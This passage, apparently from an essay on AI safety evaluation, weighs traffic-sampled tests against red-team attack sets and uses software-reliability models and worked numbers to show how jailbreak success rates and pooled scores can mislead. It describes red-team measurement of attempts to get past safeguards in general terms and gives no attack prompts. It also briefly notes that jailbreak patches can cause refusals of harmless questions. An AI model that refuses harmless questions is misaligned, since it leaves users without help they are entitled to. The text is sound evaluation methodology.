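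Red teams also rely on past experience, since they know mainly the attacks that people have already tried. But unlike logs, they can adjust to how the new model responds, and they can test a feature before any user has it.

Worst-case testing usually involves weights too. Reporting only the worst result requires no weights, but most red-team results are success rates, which depend on how much each case counts. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that such a rate estimates a quantity that depends on a threat model. The threat model specifies what counts as success, how common each harmful goal is, and what resources and information the attacker has. A rate measured under one threat model therefore doesn't support claims about another.

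The measured success rate also depends on the number of tries. If an attack works 10% of the time and each try is independent, an attacker who tries 20 times has an 88% chance of succeeding at least once. For the same attack on the same model, a study that counts single tries would report 10%, and one that counts the best of 20 would report 88%.

### The same dispute in software testing

Software engineers had a version of this argument in the 1990s. Musa (1993), in *Operational profiles in software-reliability engineering*, proposed basing tests on an operational profile, a numerical description of how people will use a system. This is equivalent to the deployment distribution. One practical reason he gave was that if a deadline forces a company to stop testing and ship, the most-used functions will have received the most testing.

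In StickyMinds' *More Reliable Software Faster and Cheaper*, Musa later illustrated the method with a call-forwarding service. Processing fax calls made up 17% of use, so it got 85 of the 500 test cases. But the procedure that ran the tests also adjusted their frequencies for critical operations, so even this early method didn't simply copy traffic.

Musa says that problems reported by customers fell tenfold when AT&T applied his wider approach to two releases of a switching system, but he was promoting that approach. It also covers reliability targets and when to stop testing, so the figure doesn't isolate the effect of realistic tests.

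Laurie Williams (2014), in *An Introduction to Software Reliability Engineering*, uses a small example to show why usage matters. Operation A accounts for 90% of use and operation B for 10%. Each has ten faults, and a tester has ten hours to find and fix them, at one hour per fault. Williams compares splitting the time equally with splitting it in proportion to use, weighting each remaining fault by how often users would meet it. The table adds two more extreme plans and a column in which each fault in B does 50 times as much damage.

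| Hours on A and B | Remaining faults, weighted by use | Same, with B's faults 50 times as harmful |
|---|---|---|
| 10 and 0 | 1.0 | 50.0 |
| 9 and 1 | 1.8 | 45.9 |
| 5 and 5 | 5.0 | 29.5 |
| 0 and 10 | 9.0 | 9.0 |

The best plan ignores B when operations are weighted only by use, but the ranking of plans reverses when severity is included. Williams's tutorial lets testers skip an operation only if it is both very rare and non-critical, which guards against neglecting B.

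### When each kind of testing wins

Frankl and colleagues used a mathematical model to compare two kinds of testing. Operational testing samples inputs from expected use, while debug testing selects inputs that testers think will expose faults. The researchers assumed that testers fix every failure they find, and judged each method by the failure rate that remained in use.

A failure region is a set of inputs that a single fix would put right. Let $p_i$ be the chance that an input from real use falls in region $i$, and $d_i$ the chance that a debug test does. After $T$ tests, the expected failure rates in use are

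$$\text{operational: }\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)^T,\qquad \text{debug: }\sum_i p_i(1-d_i)^T.$$

With only one region, debug testing is better if $d$ is larger than $p$, assuming both kinds of test take the same effort. With several regions, testers can find many failures and still achieve little, a situation Frankl and colleagues call the "debugger's nightmare".

For example, suppose a chatbot has one common fault that affects one message in 1,000 and 50 jailbreak faults that each affect one message in 10 million. Each red-team prompt has a 1% chance of hitting any given jailbreak fault but only a 0.01% chance of hitting the common one. After 500 prompts, the red team will probably have found all or nearly all of the jailbreak faults, but fixing every fault it found would lower the failure rate by only about 5% on average. Testing 500 random messages from traffic and fixing the faults they reveal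 would lower it by 39% on average, almost entirely because they might reveal the common fault.

If each jailbreak failure does 10,000 times as much harm as the common one, the red team removes about 97% of the expected harm and the random messages remove less than 1%. Frankl and colleagues acknowledge that their model ignores severity, so its results apply to failure rates, not to harm.

Debug testing can also do well on average but miss a target. In one of the paper's examples, a program has one large fault with a failure rate of 1% and five small ones at 0.1% each. Testers run six tests and want to get the total failure rate down to 1% or less. Each debug test looks for a different fault, and the one for the large fault has only a 1% chance of finding it.

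| Method | Expected failure rate afterwards | Chance of reaching the target |
|---|---|---|
| Operational testing | 1.44% | 5.8% |
| Debug testing, certain to find each small fault | 0.99% | 100% |
| Debug testing, 70% chance for each small fault | 1.14% | 17.6% |
| Debug testing, 50% chance for each small fault | 1.24% | 4.1% |
| Debug testing, certain for four small faults, 1% for the fifth | 1.09% | 2.0% |

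The paper gives the expected rate in the second row as 0.10%, but its assumptions imply 0.99%. Testers with a 50% chance of finding each small fault have very good intuition, yet they are less likely to reach the target than testers who sample from ordinary use. However, this result is sensitive to the target. If the target were 1.1%, the testers in the last row would always reach it.

Which method is better can also change as testing continues. In another example, debug testing is ahead after 400 tests because it quickly finds the largest fault. Operational testing catches up at about 1,318 tests and is well ahead after 10,000 tests, since debug tests rarely hit the remaining small faults.

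Only debug testing has much chance of finding faults that users almost never trigger. But it can't show how reliable the program has become, and testers may look for faults in the wrong places. Frankl and colleagues cite preliminary results suggesting that even a debug tester who does better on average would get less consistent results, and so would be more likely to leave a program with an unacceptable failure rate. *Comparing the Effectiveness of Testing Methods in Improving Programs* (Strigini and Pizza, 1998) examines how differences in program quality affect the comparison.

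### Where the analogy fails

Frankl and colleagues assume that a given input always produces the same result, that testers notice every failure, and that a fix repairs a whole failure region without causing new failures. These assumptions keep the mathematics manageable, but none holds for language models. A chatbot can answer the same question safely nine times and badly the tenth, and graders miss some of the bad answers.

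The assumption about fixes may matter most. Shen and colleagues' tests of GPT-3.5 showed that blocking a known jailbreak may not stop reworded versions and can make the model refuse harmless questions. Finding a fault in a language model may therefore reduce failures less than the formulas predict. This weakens the case for debug testing more than the case for operational testing, which still yields an estimate of the failure rate if nobody fixes anything.

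The model also holds the operational profile constant. In the chatbot example, a jailbreak fault that affects one message in 10 million could affect one in 1,000 after someone posts the jailbreak on a popular forum. The jailbreak fault would then contribute as much to the failure rate as the common fault, and the red team's fix would look far more valuable.

Frankl and colleagues make one recommendation that does apply to AI testing. They advise organisations to measure how debuggers' tests compare with operational ones, and not to trust debuggers' judgement of their own ability. An AI developer could do this by checking how many of the failures seen in recent traffic its red team had found before release.

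### Test sets that combine the two

The software analysis gives some support for mixing. Suppose users trigger fault A with 1% of inputs and fault B with 0.01%. A tester can aim at either fault, and each test has a 10% chance in total of hitting one of them. The lowest expected failure rate comes from dividing that 10% so that

$$p_A(1-d_A)^{T-1}=p_B(1-d_B)^{T-1}.$$

With 10 tests, no division satisfies this, and the tester should aim only at A. With 100 tests, about 72% of the effort should go to A, and with 1,000, about 52%. Matching real use would put 99% of the effort into A for any number of tests. A developer who can run many tests and wants to find and fix faults should therefore spread them much more evenly than traffic is spread, even before considering severity.

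Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, describe a mixed design from Forum AI, which uses panels of experts to develop automated evaluations. They say the prompts have to balance two goals "in genuine tension": resembling what users ask, and probing known weaknesses with enough high-risk prompts to produce meaningful statistics. They use prompts from three sources:

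- real questions, with the users' messy phrasing mostly left alone
- prompts that experts write about situations users rarely bring up
- synthetic prompts that fill gaps or provide matched pairs for controlled comparisons

Forum AI aims to keep about 65% of its test set the same from one evaluation cycle to the next, so that scores are comparable over time, and to change the rest as the subject changes. The 65% covers every prompt in this stable core, whatever its source, so it is not the share of real prompts. Forum AI fixes the core before each run and keeps the test sets private so that companies can't tune their models to them.

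A stable core helps only if the developer reports its score separately. Suppose a model fails on 10% of all prompts in the first cycle. In the next cycle it still fails on 10% of the core, but it fails on 20% of the new prompts, which are harder and make up 35% of the set. The overall failure rate rises to 13.5% although the model hasn't changed. However, the core will gradually stop resembling current traffic, and its score won't show this.

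Each prompt should also be labelled by source. Real questions can support an estimate of a failure rate if the sampling was representative, but including expert-written prompts in the average would bias it. With the labels, the developer can use one collection both to estimate failure rates and to test worst cases. Oversampling, as in the pharmacy test that used 5,000 messages with weights in pounds, can also serve both purposes if the developer records the sampling weights.

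### What developers say about their own tests

OpenAI says the industry usually tests models on a mixture of synthetic, handwritten and real prompts that testers chose for being difficult, severe or adversarial. It uses its own hard set, Challenging Prompts, in both launch decisions and system cards. OpenAI warns that sets built around particular misbehaviours may be less informative about how often those misbehaviours occur across all use. GPT-5.4's failure rate on the harassment prompts differs from its rate in ChatGPT by a factor of about 350.

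OpenAI calls deployment simulation, its realistic test, "a complement to, not a replacement for" adversarial testing, red-teaming and targeted work on rare risks. The simulation's predictions are occasionally far off, which complicates decisions. If it predicts a big rise in some misbehaviour, the company may not know whether the model has got worse or the prediction is wrong.

Anthropic's caution about Petri's absolute scores, described earlier, supports the same conclusion. The scores are more useful for comparing models than for predicting how often users will see a problem.

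These warnings are sensible, but a system card that shows a hard-set score beside a traffic forecast can still confuse readers who don't know how each set was made. It is even harder to judge what a hard-set score means for ordinary users when there is no forecast beside it, as in OpenAI's August update on GPT-5.6.

### Two failures in one score

Suppose a developer must choose between two models for a shop's chat assistant. Both sometimes give the wrong opening hours, a common but mild failure. Under attack, they also sometimes explain how to make a dangerous chemical from products the shop sells, which is rare but catastrophic. The developer tests each model on 1,000 messages from real traffic and 1,000 attacks.

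| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong opening hours, traffic set | 20 (2.0%) | 5 (0.5%) |
| Dangerous instructions, attack set | 10 (1.0%) | 25 (2.5%) |
| Both sets pooled | 30 (1.5%) | 30 (1.5%) |

The pooled scores are identical, although the models have different problems. The ranking also depends on the sizes of the sets. With 3,000 traffic messages and 1,000 attacks, the same failure rates would give pooled scores of 1.75% for A and 1.0% for B. With 1,000 messages and 3,000 attacks, A would score 1.25% and B 2.0%. So the developer could make either model look safer by adding more prompts of one kind.

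The case for realistic testing is convincing for the opening hours. If the shop gets a million messages a day, A will give about 20,000 wrong answers and B about 5,000, and the attack set doesn't help estimate these numbers. The traffic set is useless for the dangerous instructions unless attacks are common enough to appear in it. The attack set shows that both models have the fault, but its rates can't be converted into a daily count without knowing how many people attack.

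With 100 attacks a day similar to those in the test, A would give dangerous instructions about once a day and B 2.5 times. B would make 15,000 fewer mild mistakes a day but 1.5 more dangerous ones, so it is the better choice only if one dangerous reply is less than 10,000 times as bad as one wrong answer about opening hours. With 10 attacks a day, the threshold is 100,000 times, and with 1,000 attacks it is 1,000 times.

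Most people would probably put the harm of the chemical instructions well above any of these thresholds and choose A. Others may disagree, but they can see what they disagree about. A severity-weighted score would produce a single number by fixing in advance the severity and the number of attacks, the two things the developer knows least about. The developer might also reasonably reject both models until someone fixes the dangerous fault.

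### What to report for each set

For each test set, a developer should report where the prompts came from, when someone collected or wrote them, how the score weights them, and what claim the result supports. For attacks, the report should also define success and give the number of tries, because Chouldechova and colleagues' argument implies that the rate has no clear meaning without them. Here is how the entries might look for an invented release:

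| | Traffic set | Attack set |
|---|---|---|
| Source | 3,000 messages drawn at random from the public chat page, excluding business accounts | 600 harmful requests in 12 categories, each attacked by hired testers |
| Date | September 1–14, 2026, before photo uploads were available | September 2026, written against the version planned for release |
| Weighting | Every message counts equally | Every category counts equally; an attack succeeds if any of 20 tries gives usable instructions |
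| Result | 60 bad replies | Successful attacks in 9 of 12 categories |
| Claim it supports | About 2% of messages like these get a bad reply (95% interval roughly 1.5% to 2.6%) | Skilled testers can get past the safeguards in at least 9 categories within 20 tries |
| Claim it doesn't support | The model is safe against attack, or handles photos well | A particular share of users will receive harmful instructions |
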